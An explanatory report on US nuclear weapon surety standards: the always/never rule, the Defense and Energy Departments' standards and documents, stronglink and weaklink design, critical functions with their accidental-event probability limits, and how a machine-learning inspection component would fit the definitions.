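# US Nuclear Weapon Surety Standards, Critical Functions and Machine Learning

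## Background: what nuclear surety is and who sets its rules

Nuclear surety is the combined safety, security and control of nuclear weapons and weapon systems. In the United States, the word also refers to a government programme of standards, design rules, certifications and inspections that covers each weapon from its first design to its dismantlement. The American nuclear community has no universally accepted definition of surety, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's Nuclear Matters Handbook. *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), the top-level instruction in the department's public rules, gives its working definition as the policies, procedures, controls and actions that ensure no incident involving a weapon, no unauthorized detonation and no loss of the weapon's effectiveness.

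### Always and never

The last item in that definition makes surety broader than safety. A weapon that fails to work also counts as a surety failure, because the United States requires its weapons always to detonate on target when the President orders it and never to detonate at any other time or for any other reason. Insiders call these opposing requirements the always/never rule.

A nuclear weapon must work on command but never go off by accident or without authorization. Either requirement would be easy to meet alone, since a weapon with no detonators would never go off by accident and one wired to a single switch would nearly always go off on command. But a measure that helps meet one requirement tends to threaten the other. For example, a lock that stops a thief from using the weapon can also jam when the crew needs to use it.

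Modern warheads show how designers handle the conflict. According to the Department of Defense handbook, the parts essential to detonation sit inside a barrier that keeps out stray electrical energy. A switch called a stronglink lets energy through the barrier only when it receives one particular coded pattern, and it can withstand a severe accident. Near it is a weaklink, a part the weapon needs in order to detonate. The weaklink has to work in ordinary service but fails at fairly low levels of heat or shock. In a fire, it fails and disables the weapon before the barrier melts.

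The handbook also separates safety from reliability, and much of the argument about software depends on this distinction. Reliability is the probability that the weapon performs as its designers intended. Safety concerns how things fail, and it has to hold in an accident whether or not anyone intervenes, so designers prefer passive protections to active ones. A superb record of doing its job shows that a component is reliable, but not how it will behave when it breaks.

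A positive measure is a design feature, safeguard or procedure that exists specifically to keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. Use control is the group of positive measures that allow authorized use and prevent or delay unauthorized use, so it covers both halves of the rule. Saboteurs can try to cause unauthorized use or prevent authorized use. In *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), the Department of Energy guards against what it calls denial of authorized use. This includes cases in which people merely come to believe that a critical component is not working properly.

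### The weapon system and its planned path

Surety rules cover much more than the bomb or warhead. The Department of Defense instruction defines a nuclear weapon system as a weapon and a means of delivering it to the target, together with the associated support equipment, facilities, procedures and people, and any vehicles specific to its transport. The system therefore includes the bomber, the storage building, the checklist and the technician. The rules can also apply to software far from any warhead. *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (Department of the Air Force, 2020) applies even to programs that only test the connection between a delivery platform and its weapon.

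Nuclear command and control is a related subject, governed by a separate, classified directive. It is the President's exercise of authority over nuclear operations through established lines of command. Public debate about AI and nuclear weapons usually concerns early warning and aids to presidential decisions, which belong largely to command and control rather than surety. The two subjects overlap at the point where the weapon system receives an authorization code.

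Each weapon also has a stockpile-to-target sequence, a document that sets out the weapon's planned path from storage through assembly, testing and transport to delivery on the target, and the physical and digital environments it will meet on the way. A companion document, the military characteristics, specifies for the Energy Department the performance and physical form the military needs. Together, the two documents divide the weapon's environments into normal and abnormal.

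A weapon must survive a normal environment without losing reliability. The handbook's examples include temperatures from minus 180 to plus 155 degrees Fahrenheit, the 10 g jolt of a missile launch, and the shock of a container dropping up to two inches. In an abnormal environment, such as an aircraft crash, a lightning strike, a fire aboard ship, or a bullet impact, the weapon is not expected to stay fully reliable. Both the "always" and "never" demands apply in normal environments, but only "never" applies in full in abnormal ones. A warhead in a burning aircraft may be ruined, but it must not produce a nuclear yield.

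Planners specify what these categories cover for each weapon. Criteria often refer to *credible* abnormal environments, meaning accidents that could plausibly happen, and designers work to that list. The Department of Energy uses "normal" and "abnormal" a little differently for work in its own plants, where a normal environment is the one in which staff expect to carry out an operation on a nuclear explosive.

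### Who answers for which part

The Departments of Energy and Defense divide responsibility for nuclear weapons between the warhead and the systems that carry it. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the Department of Energy, designs, produces and eventually dismantles the weapons, and moves them to and from military sites. It relies on three laboratories for design work, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The Department of Defense, called the Department of War in newer documents, has custody of a weapon for most of its life and is responsible for the aircraft, missiles and submarines that deliver it. A 1983 memorandum between the two departments reaffirmed that both must judge surety, so that neither is the sole judge of its own work.

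The Energy and Defense Departments also divide the work of certification. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), the Energy Department designs, tests and analyses the weapon for safety. A joint review group then checks the weapon against its requirements, the Energy Department records the safety certification in its final design report, and the Defense Department accepts the weapon as certified.

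On the delivery side, by contrast, a programme manager designs and tests the weapon system, separate analysts examine it, and the military department concerned certifies it. The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment must also approve the safety rules under which crews will operate it. This second certification is meant only to ensure that the equipment around a weapon does not impose an abnormal environment on it, send it an unintended signal, or help someone send it an unauthorized one.

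The Departments of Energy and War share responsibility for the interface between a warhead and its carrier. *Nuclear Weapon Surety Interface with the Department of War* (Department of Energy, 2026) requires NNSA to provide a voting member for the military's safety study groups and to concur or refuse to concur with proposed safety rules. Disputes that the two departments cannot settle go to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body that Congress established.

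The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codemaking and codebreaking service, supplies the secrets on which use control depends. The Week, in *Generating the nuclear codes and more*, reports that the agency generates and distributes all the unlock and launch codes through a largely underground facility in Maryland. The NSA also has limited authority to certify software. According to the Department of the Air Force software manual, it certifies software that it has produced, maintained and qualified for equipment it provides, such as keys, codes and algorithms.

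The Air Force does not recertify such software, or software that the Energy Department has qualified for its own equipment. The exemption applies only while the software's environment stays identical, including the processor architecture, clock rate, operating system and compiler. If Energy Department software performs nuclear-related functions on hardware that the Air Force maintains and qualifies, the Air Force begins its own certification process. These rules suggest that the Energy Department would review a machine-learning component inside a warhead, and the Air Force would review one in a bomber's weapon controls.

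### The order of documents, and what is secret

The rules run from presidential policy down to requirements for designers, with more detail at each level. Presidential Policy Directive 35, issued in December 2015, is at the top. Below it, the Defense Department's instruction sets four short standards to guard against accidental yield, deliberate misuse, inadvertent use and unauthorized access. The department's manual turns these standards into procedures.

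Each military service writes its own rules. The Air Force's are the most useful to an outsider because they include a manual devoted to software. *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (Department of the Air Force, 2026) adopts the Defense Department's instruction and manual as policy. *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) implements that policy, and two design manuals sit below it, one for software and one for the weapon system as a whole. The Department of the Air Force (2023) amended the weapon system manual with a memorandum that was to expire after one year unless a later edition incorporated it.

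| Level | Document | Date | Open to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Policy Directive 35 | 2015 | No (Secret) |
| Defense Department policy | Department of Defense Instruction 3150.02 | 2024 | Yes |
| Defense Department procedure | Department of Defense Manual 3150.02 | 2014, changed 2021 | Yes |
| Service policy | Department of the Air Force Policy Directive 91-1 | 2026 | Yes |
| Service programme | Department of the Air Force Instruction 91-101 | 2020, changed 2022 | Yes |
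| System design criteria | Department of the Air Force Manual 91-118 | 2020, changed 2023 | Yes |
| Software design criteria | Department of the Air Force Manual 91-119 | 2020, changed 2022 | Yes |

The newest wording of the fourth surety standard is not yet in effect. It comes from the December 2024 instruction, which the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* presented as an important update that brought cybersecurity into the management of surety risk. Under the instruction, changes to the standards take effect only after the department publishes new implementing documents and the services revise theirs. In July 2026, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* still listed the 2021 version of the implementing manual, which has the older wording. Both Air Force design manuals also use the older wording.

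Secrecy limits what a public account can cover. The presidential directive is classified, and so are the Defense Department's directive on nuclear command and control, its instruction on controlling the use of nuclear weapons, its communications-security standards for command and control, and its weapon security manual. The Energy Department puts the delay times that use-control equipment must achieve in a classified attachment to its surety order.

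A special category of information called Sigma 14 covers how someone might deliberately cause an unauthorized detonation, including ways to bypass the protections. The Defense Department considers this information so sensitive that it bars anyone with Sigma 14 access from the two-person teams that can get near a weapon. The Air Force releases its design and software criteria without restriction, but outsiders cannot check them against a real lock or a real list of feared attacks. A classified document could also add a stricter or looser rule about machine learning that does not appear in any public text.

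### Machine-learning components

The 2024 instruction directs officials to assess threats from "emerging and disruptive technologies", but it does not mention machine learning. The behaviour of a machine-learning component comes from parameters fitted to data, not from rules that a programmer wrote.

Suppose engineers want a program that flags damaged electrical connectors in photographs. A conventional program would contain explicit tests, such as rejecting any connector with a pin bent beyond a certain angle. For a machine-learning version, the engineers collect training data, in this case thousands of photographs that people have already marked as sound or damaged. They then set up a neural network, which multiplies the brightness values in a picture by a set of numbers, adds the results, passes the sums through a simple function, and repeats these steps many times. The multiplying numbers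 are the network's main parameters. They start out more or less random, so the network's first classifications are useless. A training program measures the error on batch after batch of examples and adjusts the parameters slightly each time to reduce it. The installed program consists of this arithmetic and the trained parameters, which can number anywhere from a few thousand to many billions.

Engineers often stop training a network before they put it to use. The parameters of this frozen network no longer change, so it will normally produce the same output for the same input if the hardware and settings stay constant. Other systems keep adjusting their parameters in service, so the component in use may later differ from the version that passed its tests.

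Freezing solves that problem, but the network remains just as hard to interpret. It contains no line such as "reject if the pin is bent". Each verdict comes from a great many parameters acting together, so an inspector could examine every one without learning why the network passed a particular connector. Developers therefore rely heavily on testing the network with examples it has not seen and measuring its error rate on them. The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that such average-case performance is not enough for nuclear command, control and communications, where decision-makers need assurances about the worst case. The same difficulty arises with a weapon system in an abnormal environment, such as a crash or shipboard fire. These events are rare, so training data will contain few of them, and a network still returns an answer when its input resembles nothing in its training.

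## The four surety standards and the meaning of safety, security and control

The Department of Defense judges every nuclear weapon system against four standards. Three of them concern the same four actions, which the department defines in its 2024 instruction. Pre-arming sets up a weapon so that a later step will start the sequence leading to a detonation. Arming readies the weapon so that a signal from its fuze will operate the firing system. Launching sends a nuclear-armed missile into flight beyond the immediate area of its launch site. Releasing separates a bomb or missile from an aircraft for its intended use. Dropping an unarmed weapon in an emergency is called jettison instead.

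### What each standard guards against

The accident standard requires that a weapon produce no nuclear yield if it is in an accident or incident, or if a crew jettisons it. One-point safety is one positive measure that serves this standard. A typical warhead uses conventional explosive to squeeze its nuclear material, and it must squeeze the material evenly to work. Designers therefore arrange the weapon so that an explosion starting at any single point, from a bullet for instance, is extremely unlikely to cause more than a trivial nuclear yield. The Department of Defense's 2014 manual requires this property to come from the nuclear design itself, without a safing device.

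The deliberate-act standard addresses people who intend to use a weapon without permission, such as a rogue crew member or a thief. It forbids anyone to deliberately pre-arm, arm, launch or release a weapon, except to carry out emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority. One protection is the permissive action link, a coded lock inside the warhead that keeps the pre-arming circuits disabled until someone enters the right code. A separate system serves the same purpose for bombs and cruise missiles aboard strategic bombers, and intercontinental missiles need a code before launch.

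The inadvertent-act standard covers the same four actions when nobody intends them, in all normal and credible abnormal environments. If a short circuit arms a bomb that then fails to explode, the bomb has met the accident standard because it produced no yield, but the arming alone violates the inadvertent-act standard. In flight tests, the services fly test units that contain real arming and firing parts and look like actual warheads, so someone could install a live warhead by mistake. As positive measures against this, staff inspect tamper-evident seals, check for markings and electrical traits that only test units have, and measure the unit's radiation.

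The department rewrote the fourth standard, on access, in 2024. It now calls for preventing unauthorized access and unauthorized actions, "by physical or digital means", that may lead to the loss of a weapon or to any of the four actions without authority. The two-person rule supports this standard by requiring at least two authorized people to be present during any operation with a weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise. They must be able to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized step in the task, so the rule also guards against honest mistakes. It works less well when the step is a change to a computer file, because a colleague watching the keyboard may not be able to tell a correct change from a harmful one.

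### From "adequate security" to "digital means"

When the Department of Defense (DoD) announced the 2024 version of the standards, Deborah Rosenblum, a senior official, said they had not changed in substance since their creation in 1960. *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program* (1996) called them safety standards. *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) renamed them surety standards without changing their content. The wording around them changed more, as the department gradually gave software and digital protection more prominence.

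| | 1996 | 2013 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Safety standards | Surety standards | Surety standards |
| Fourth standard | Ensure adequate security | Ensure adequate security | Prevent unauthorized access or actions, physical or digital |
| Software in the general list of things to certify before nuclear operations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards in the definition of positive measures | Include physical security and coded systems | "Physical safeguards" | "Safeguards" |

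Software was not exempt in 1996. A separate paragraph told the military departments to certify any software that affected nuclear safety.

The old fourth standard required only "adequate security" and left a separate security directive to define what was adequate. The department said it rewrote the standard because new weapon systems depend increasingly on digital technology, which can make information processing more predictable and reliable but can also introduce vulnerabilities.

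The department defines digital means as methods of logical access to information technology, operational technology and interfaces. Logical access means reaching a system through its data and commands, for example by logging in remotely. Operational technology is computing equipment that monitors or runs machinery. The definition covers hardware, software, firmware (the software built into a device) and other mechanisms that generate, process, protect, store or communicate data. It is broad enough to cover a neural network, so someone who altered a network's parameter file without permission would be acting by digital means.

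The department did not fully update its glossary to match. The glossary still defines unauthorized access as close physical proximity to a weapon that gives someone the opportunity to tamper with it or damage it. A remote hacker does not meet that definition, so the standard covers remote hacking only through the words "unauthorized actions". The 2014 manual defines access more broadly, as close physical *or electrical* proximity.

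The new wording changes less than it seems to for arming and launching. The deliberate-act standard has never specified a method, so arming a weapon through a computer violates the 1996 text just as arming it by hand does. By 2013 the department also required information assurance, the protection of data and computer systems, as one of its layers of defence. The main gain is that the access standard now explicitly covers a digital intrusion that *may* lead to one of the four actions, even if none of them has happened yet.

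The rewrite also narrowed the standard in one respect. The department's definition of security includes protection against sabotage and malevolent damage, whatever the result. The new standard covers only acts that may lead to the loss of a weapon or to unauthorized readying or use. An intruder who secretly disables a missile's guidance computer might cause neither, but the missile would fail when the President ordered its use. Other provisions still cover this case. The definition of surety includes preventing any loss of a weapon's effectiveness, and the instruction also requires compliance with the separate security directive.

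A changed definition also altered the accident standard, although the standard's wording stayed the same. In 2013 an "incident" was any unexpected event with potentially harmful consequences, whether accidental or intentional. The 2024 instruction defines a nuclear weapon incident as an intentional act by a suspected adversary, criminal or terrorist. It also drops "accidents" from the definition of surety, which is now only the assurance that there will be no incidents, unauthorized detonations or loss of effectiveness. Under a literal reading, surety no longer includes preventing an accident that causes none of these. The omission is probably a drafting error, because the accident standard still names accidents. In January 2026 the Department of the Air Force kept both "accidents" and "incidents" in its own definition of surety.

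### Why the old wording still applies

The new wording of the standards is on hold because paragraph 1.3 of the instruction keeps the existing implementing documents in force until new ones replace them. The rest of the instruction took effect on December 17, 2024, including a requirement that the military departments submit assessments of cybersecurity, supply-chain and disruptive-technology risks.

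Those documents include the 2014 manual, which the Department of War still listed in July 2026. The Air Force's January 2026 policy directive implements the new instruction but cites the old manual. In August 2026 the Department of Energy's order on joint work with the military still used the manual's older "safety program" title.

The Air Force has started on its share of the revisions. The photograph caption in *DAFMAN 91-119 re-write* (Catanach, 2025) describes a June 2025 session on rewriting the service's software manual, which was expected to be published later that year. A new manual would not bring the new standard into force by itself, because paragraph 1.3 also requires the department to act. In the meantime, *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* (Department of the Air Force, 2020) still binds designers.

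### Safety, security, control and "prevent"

The Department of Defense defines safety as the use of engineering and management methods to protect weapons against the risks and threats inherent in their environments, within the limits of operational effectiveness, time and cost. It has used this wording since at least 1996. The limits allow officials to reject a safer design because it would cost too much or make the weapon too hard to use.

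Security is the protection of a weapon system against loss of custody, theft, diversion, unauthorized access or actions, vandalism, sabotage and malevolent damage. Nearly all of these are things people do, usually with bad intent, whereas safety concerns hazards, which may have no human cause.

Control is broader and consists of measures to direct nuclear forces so as to guard against unauthorized use, and to keep or regain physical control of weapons. In 2013 the department divided control into use control and nuclear command and control, and described the two as a framework for "absolute control" at all times. The 2024 definition includes operational, use and physical control, and drops the word "absolute".

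By definition, use control relies on design features, operating procedures, security and system safety rules. Some protections therefore belong to more than one of the three categories of safety, security and control.

A positive measure must exist *expressly* for surety. A heavy casing chosen only because it survives launch would not be a positive measure, even if it could also slow down a thief. The 1996 definition was looser and included any control used to enhance safety and to reduce the likelihood, severity or consequences of an accident or hostile act.

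All four standards now begin with "prevent". The department defines the word as minimizing the possibility of an undesired event and adds that it "does not imply absolute assurance". Its 2014 manual similarly describes positive measures as offering "acceptable assurance". Designers apply these measures in layers to reduce the number of places where a single failure could defeat the system. A reviewer therefore could not reject a trained network under the four standards merely because nobody can prove that it will never make a mistake, but would have to ask how likely a dangerous mistake is and what other measures guard against it. The department sets numerical limits for some functions.

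### One corrupted file, three kinds of failure

A case of corrupted software shows how these definitions overlap. Suppose technicians install a program on the computer that connects a bomber to its bombs. A few instructions in the installed copy differ from the certified version, and the program sends a pre-arming signal during a routine check.

If a faulty memory chip altered the instructions, the event is a safety failure under the inadvertent-act standard. If a supplier's employee altered them deliberately, it is sabotage, which is a security failure under the deliberate-act and access standards. In both cases it is also a failure of control, because the system readied a weapon without authority. Investigators could find the same altered file in both cases and be unable to classify the event until they learned how the file was altered.

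If the altered program rejects valid codes, use control has failed because an authorized crew cannot proceed, even though no weapon is closer to detonating. The cause might again be a faulty chip or a saboteur.

Random faults and sabotage call for different defences. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file to reveal changes. It will catch most random corruption, but a saboteur who can replace both the file and the stored checksum can defeat it. A digital signature is harder to forge because producing a valid one requires a secret key. But if the signature checker breaks, it may reject legitimate software and leave the crew unable to use the weapon.

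The instruction therefore requires officials making a decision about safety, security or control to consider its effect on the other two. The Department of Energy has a similar rule. Its *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) required staff to check whether a control that helped one part of surety harmed another. The 2026 replacement, which has the same title, also requires them to document the trade-offs, which gives later reviewers a record of who accepted which risk.

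### The Energy Department's second barrier

The Department of Energy has its own six surety standards, which it reissued on August 5, 2026. Four govern nuclear explosive operations, meaning any activity that involves a nuclear explosive, such as assembling or dismantling a weapon. The other two govern the design of new and refurbished weapons.

The first two standards are stricter in form than any of the Defense Department's four. Staff must identify each credible scenario that could lead to an unintended nuclear detonation or a violent reaction of the weapon's conventional explosive. A positive measure must interrupt each scenario, and a second, independent measure must interrupt it if the first fails. The Defense Department asks for layers of protection, but its four standards do not specify a number.

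For example, suppose workers use an electrical tester near a weapon's detonator cables, and a fault in the tester could send too much current into the cables. The first barrier might be a resistor that limits the current under any fault. The second might be a cover that keeps the tester's probes from touching the cables. If each barrier can stop the scenario alone, the operation meets both standards. But if the cover worked only while the resistor was intact, the department would count the two as a single measure, because measures that depend on each other satisfy only one requirement.

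The department prefers the first measure to act as early in the scenario as practical and the second as late as possible. It ranks eliminating the hazard first, then engineered protections, and then rules and procedures. An operation that lacks the second measure can go ahead only if staff achieve adequate safety by other means and the Under Secretary for Nuclear Security approves.

Of the other two standards for operations, one calls for measures against unauthorized access, intentional damage, misuse and theft, and the other for measures against malevolent acts that could lead to deliberate unauthorized use. Under the design standards, a new or refurbished weapon *must* have features that prevent a detonation in an adverse environment or after an unauthorized act, and *should* have features that prevent deliberate unauthorized use after a malevolent act.

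The two departments also interpret "prevent" differently. The Energy Department says the word implies "an absolute assurance that cannot be guaranteed", but still makes preventing an unintended or unauthorized detonation a primary goal. The Defense Department defines the word less strictly, as something achievable, so in practice neither department promises zero risk.

The departments also disagree about when unauthorized use begins. The Energy Department's 2026 definition covers an unauthorized nuclear detonation or the theft of a nuclear explosive. For weapon systems, the Defense Department also includes any intentional pre-arming, arming, launch or release without proper approval. If a saboteur armed a bomb that never exploded, the Defense Department would count it as deliberate unauthorized use, while the Energy Department would call it a deliberate unauthorized act but not use.

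The Energy Department more explicitly addresses sabotage that leaves a weapon useless. Its 2026 use-control order protects against both unauthorized use and denial of authorized use. It requires measures against parts with malicious content that could override use control or degrade the weapon's functions, and it covers cybersecurity from design and coding through production and upkeep. Staff must also assess whether weapon systems and their code "have been subverted or corrupted". The 2024 version called for assessments that they "have not been", which presupposed the answer.

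### A component that errs without breaking

Most of these definitions assume that something breaks or somebody does something wrong, but a machine-learning component can cause harm without either. For example, a frozen network that checks photographs of electrical connectors before technicians apply power might pass a connector with a bent pin that could carry current into the wrong circuit. This can happen when the camera and computer work correctly, the parameters are the ones reviewers approved, and nobody has interfered. Neither department mentions such a case in its surety standards, so the following conclusions are inferences from the wording.

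The accident standard would apply whatever the cause, because it concerns only whether a weapon in an accident produces a yield. The inadvertent-act standard would apply if the mistake led to pre-arming, arming, launch or release. The deliberate-act standard would not apply, since nobody intended the result. Whether the access standard would apply is less clear, because the Defense Department does not define "unauthorized action". Its definition of security lists the phrase alongside vandalism and sabotage, which suggests that the department had people in mind.

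The error fits the definition of safety easily, because faulty inspection equipment is a risk in the weapon's surroundings. It fits less well into inadvertent launch analysis, one of the Defense Department's methods for studying safety, which looks for technical malfunctions, natural events and human errors that could lead to unintended use. Analysts could call the network's mistake a malfunction, or trace it to the people who chose the training photographs, but they will miss it if they look only for broken parts and careless mistakes.

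An accidental flaw in the network can matter for security. Suppose the network passes damaged connectors whenever a certain kind of smudge appears on them. An adversary who discovered this could add the smudge on purpose. The Energy Department defines system assurance as justified confidence that a system works as intended and is free of exploitable vulnerabilities, including those its designers introduced unintentionally. The flaw would therefore be an assurance problem even before anyone exploited it.

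Use control must allow authorized missions, and a network that rejects too many sound connectors could delay one. Such false alarms would probably not count as "denial of authorized use" under the Energy Department's definition, which requires an unauthorized act.

The clearest rule applies to positive measures. Under the Defense Department's definition, a network would count as one only if the department had installed it expressly for surety and not, say, to save inspectors time. The Energy Department considers a positive measure to have failed if it does not perform its function during a dangerous sequence of events. A network that misses the bent pin has therefore failed, even though nothing in it has broken, and the second measure has to stop the sequence.

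A second network might be a poor choice for that job. If engineers trained both networks on the same photographs, both could miss the same unusual defect, and reviewers would have good reason to doubt that the two measures were independent. A socket shaped to block connectors with bent pins would be easier to justify, because it would not depend on photographs.

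## Which functions are critical, and how rarely they may fail

A function is critical if it readies a nuclear weapon for use. The Department of the Air Force gives six examples. Four are the actions that the surety standards restrict: prearming, launching, releasing and arming. The other two are authorization, which unlocks a weapon for use, and navigation validation, which checks that a guided weapon is heading for an approved target.

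The definition depends on what a function does to the weapon, so it can exclude important functions. Safing, for example, returns a weapon to a safe state. Failing to safe a bomb could be disastrous, but safing does not fit the definition because it makes the bomb less ready for use.

In the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design and Evaluation Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* (1994), the sixth critical function was targeting, which meant preparing target data and sending it to a ground-launched missile. The current list has navigation validation instead, but the current glossary still counts anything that directly controls the targeting of a ground-launched weapon as "critical". Designers therefore could not safely assume that the rules exclude a missile's target data.

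### Energy control and information control

Designers have two ways to stop a critical function from operating by accident. Energy control keeps the necessary power away from the weapon. Information control makes the function respond only to a particular coded pattern, however much power is present.

Energy control is the simpler idea. In the 1950s, most safety switches in nuclear weapons had small motors that ran on 28-volt aircraft power, according to *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998). Any 28-volt supply that reached the motor could turn the switch, so safety depended on keeping 28-volt power from the motor until the crew wanted it.

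The Department of the Air Force still has rules for systems of this kind. Designers must separate the critical circuits from all other circuits, physically and electrically. Test currents must be no more than a tenth of the highest current that will not fire the most sensitive component.

Energy control can fail when an accident connects ordinary aircraft wiring to the wrong place. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two bombs, one of which came down under its parachute. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* recounts that the breakup and fall damaged or activated three of that bomb's four safety mechanisms. A single low-voltage switch, still set to "safe", kept the firing signal from the explosives. A Sandia engineer later pointed out that short circuits and human error had turned on the same kind of switch in other bombs during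 flights.

Information control deals with this problem by requiring a unique signal, a coded pattern that operates only one critical function and is very unlikely to arise by accident. When evaluators judge such a system, they assume that a damaged aircraft could supply enough electricity to operate the switch, and they estimate how likely that electricity is to arrive in the right pattern.

The stronglink is the hardware that recognizes the pattern. Plummer and Greenwood describe its four basic parts. A driver, such as a motor, moves the mechanism. A discriminator checks whether the movements follow the right pattern. An energy control element, such as a pair of electrical contacts, opens or closes the path for power. A monitor reports which state the switch is in.

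The pattern often has 24 steps, and each step is one of two possible movements. If both movements were equally likely at every step, a random sequence would match about once in 16.8 million tries. But a real electrical fault, such as a short circuit, might produce a long run of identical pulses, so analysts choose patterns that do not resemble natural signals. Most stronglinks also allow only one attempt. After a wrong step, the mechanism locks, and further signals cannot operate or reset it.

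Engineers call the space inside the weapon's protective barrier the exclusion region. According to the Department of Defense, a modern weapon has two stronglinks along the path into this region. The intent stronglink responds to a pattern that a person must enter and that the weapon must not store. The trajectory stronglink responds to a different pattern, which a sensing system inside the weapon supplies when the weapon follows its expected flight path.

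The weaklink, the part designed to fail first in a fire, is commonly a capacitor that stores the electrical energy for the detonators. In some early designs the capacitor was not close to the stronglink, so a local hot spot could damage the stronglink first.

Plummer and Greenwood wrote in 1998 that stronglinks had always been mechanical because mechanical devices behave predictably. They also noted that the oldest weapons then in the stockpile had no stronglinks that used unique signals.

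### One bomb, from authorization to arming

Suppose a bomber with a crew of two carries a guided bomb that uses information control. Authorization comes first, when an order to use the bomb arrives through the command and control system along with the information that unlocks the permissive action link. Until then, the lock must block any attempt to prearm or arm the bomb. Unlocking it leaves both stronglinks in their safe positions.

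The Department of the Air Force requires that the crew be able to relock or safe the bomb at any time before release, whatever state the lock is in. The lock must also give a warning if anyone attacks or bypasses it. The warning must stay on until authorized staff reset it, which prevents an attacker from hiding the attempt.

Prearming signals to the bomb that the crew wants a nuclear detonation. It must be independent of authorization, so that unlocking the bomb does not also prearm it. The crew first gives nuclear consent, a deliberate act under two-person control. On this bomber, the two crew members must independently operate physically separate controls.

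A signal generator then sends the unique signal to the intent stronglink. The generator must not contain the information needed to produce the signal until the moment of use, and it must erase that information afterwards. Software may carry commands between the cockpit and the bomb, but the stronglink checks the final pattern mechanically. If the pattern is right, the first switch on the path into the exclusion region closes.

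The crew can reverse prearming until the bomb leaves the aircraft. If consent lapses partway through, the aircraft must pause the process and block release until the crew restores consent.

The next function, launching, applies only to weapons with rocket motors, so this bomb does not have it. A missile needs separate commands to arm its ignition system, to make that system safe and to ignite the motor. The ignition command must have no effect unless the arm command has arrived. On a ground-launched missile, designers also may not treat a missing "arm" signal as a "safe" signal, or the reverse, because a broken wire could then act as a command. Operators must be able to disarm the ignition system, though they cannot undo ignition.

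Dropping the bomb takes two commands, one to unlock the rack and one to release the bomb. The rack's mechanical lock must hold the bomb even if the release mechanism pushes with its full force. Unlocking it takes two separate human actions and active nuclear consent. The lock must close again if its unlocking power fails or the crew withdraws consent, and a fault in the lock must not be able to drop the bomb.

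Before the bomb can arm, it must receive a positive indication that it has separated completely from the aircraft, and its sensors must detect the conditions of a real delivery, such as the expected deceleration. The trajectory stronglink then receives its own pattern and completes the path into the exclusion region. After that, a signal from the fuze can detonate the weapon. According to the U.S. Air Force, that signal might come from a radar, a timer or contact with the ground.

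The current rules do not require arming to be reversible, but they require stored energy to drain automatically if the arming power fails.

Because this bomb is guided, it also needs navigation validation before it can arm. Before release, the aircraft gives the bomb's navigation system its starting position, speed and orientation, a process called transfer alignment. After release, the bomb's guidance unit compares its predicted path with the authorized target. If it cannot guide the bomb to a point within the target's boundaries, it must withhold the validation signal, and the bomb must not produce a nuclear yield. The 1994 manual put a similar requirement under the heading "Protection of Friendly Territory".

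Two further rules apply to the whole sequence. The failure of a single component must not authorize, prearm, arm, launch or release a weapon. Before authorized nuclear actions begin, two independent human errors or unauthorized acts must not do so either. Two-person consent is therefore not enough protection on its own, since both people could make a mistake.

### The limits in numbers

The Department of the Air Force also limits how often faults may accidentally set off each function in normal environments. Any certified equipment that connects to a critical function must demonstrate compliance with these limits.

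| Function | Accidental event | Probability must be below | Counted per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | None listed | No limit | – |
| Prearming | The system sends the prearm signals | 1 in 1 million | Delivery vehicle, over the system's lifetime |
| Arming | The arming and fuzing system fails after prearming but before launch or release | 1 in 10,000 | Prearmed weapon |
| Launching | The rocket motor ignites | 1 in 10 million | Missile, over the system's lifetime |
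| Launching | A ground-launched missile runs through its launch programme | 1 in 1 trillion | Missile, over the system's lifetime |
| Releasing | A weapon drops while the release system is locked | 1 in 1 million | Weapon station, over the system's lifetime |
| Releasing | A weapon drops while the release system is unlocked | 1 in 1,000 | Unlocking |
| Navigation validation | The system wrongly issues a signal of good alignment or valid navigation | 1 in 1,000 | Missile |
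| Not a critical function | Power or signals other than the prearm command reach the warhead's connection | 1 in 10,000 | Delivery vehicle, over the system's lifetime |

For intercontinental missiles, the arming limit applies after launch but before the missile releases its warheads.

The limits for unlocked and locked racks have different units, so their numbers can't be compared directly. The limit of 1 in 1,000 for an unlocked rack applies each time a crew unlocks it, which crews rarely do. The limit for a locked rack covers the weapon station's entire service life.

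The strictest limit, 1 in 1 trillion, is for an "inadvertent programmed launch", in which a missile enters its countdown without anyone intending it and flies towards a predetermined target. If 400 missiles each just met the limit, the chance that any of them would ever launch this way would be about 1 in 2.5 billion. The limit for accidental ignition of the motor is 100,000 times looser, presumably because a motor can ignite without sending a working weapon to a target.

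Navigation validation has one of the loosest limits. By the time it operates, someone has normally launched or released the weapon on purpose, so an error would send an authorized weapon to the wrong place. The limit covers only wrongful approval of a flight path. Wrongly rejecting a good path would keep the weapon from detonating, but that is a reliability failure, which the table doesn't cover. The other rows likewise concern only the "never" half of the always/never rule.

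None of these limits covers abnormal environments. For a crash or a fire, designers of aircraft and missile systems must add positive safety features but do not have to meet a number. The weapon itself does have a limit for accidents, as one of three limits on unintended nuclear yields greater than the energy of four pounds of TNT:

| Situation | Probability of a nuclear yield must be below | Counted per |
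|---|---|---|
| The weapon has received no prearming signal and sensed no flight conditions | 1 in 1 billion | Weapon, over its stockpile lifetime |
| A crew has prearmed and deliberately launched or released the weapon, but it has received no arming signal | 1 in 10,000 | Event |
| The weapon is in an abnormal environment without its unique prearming or flight signals | 1 in 1 million | Weapon, during the exposure |

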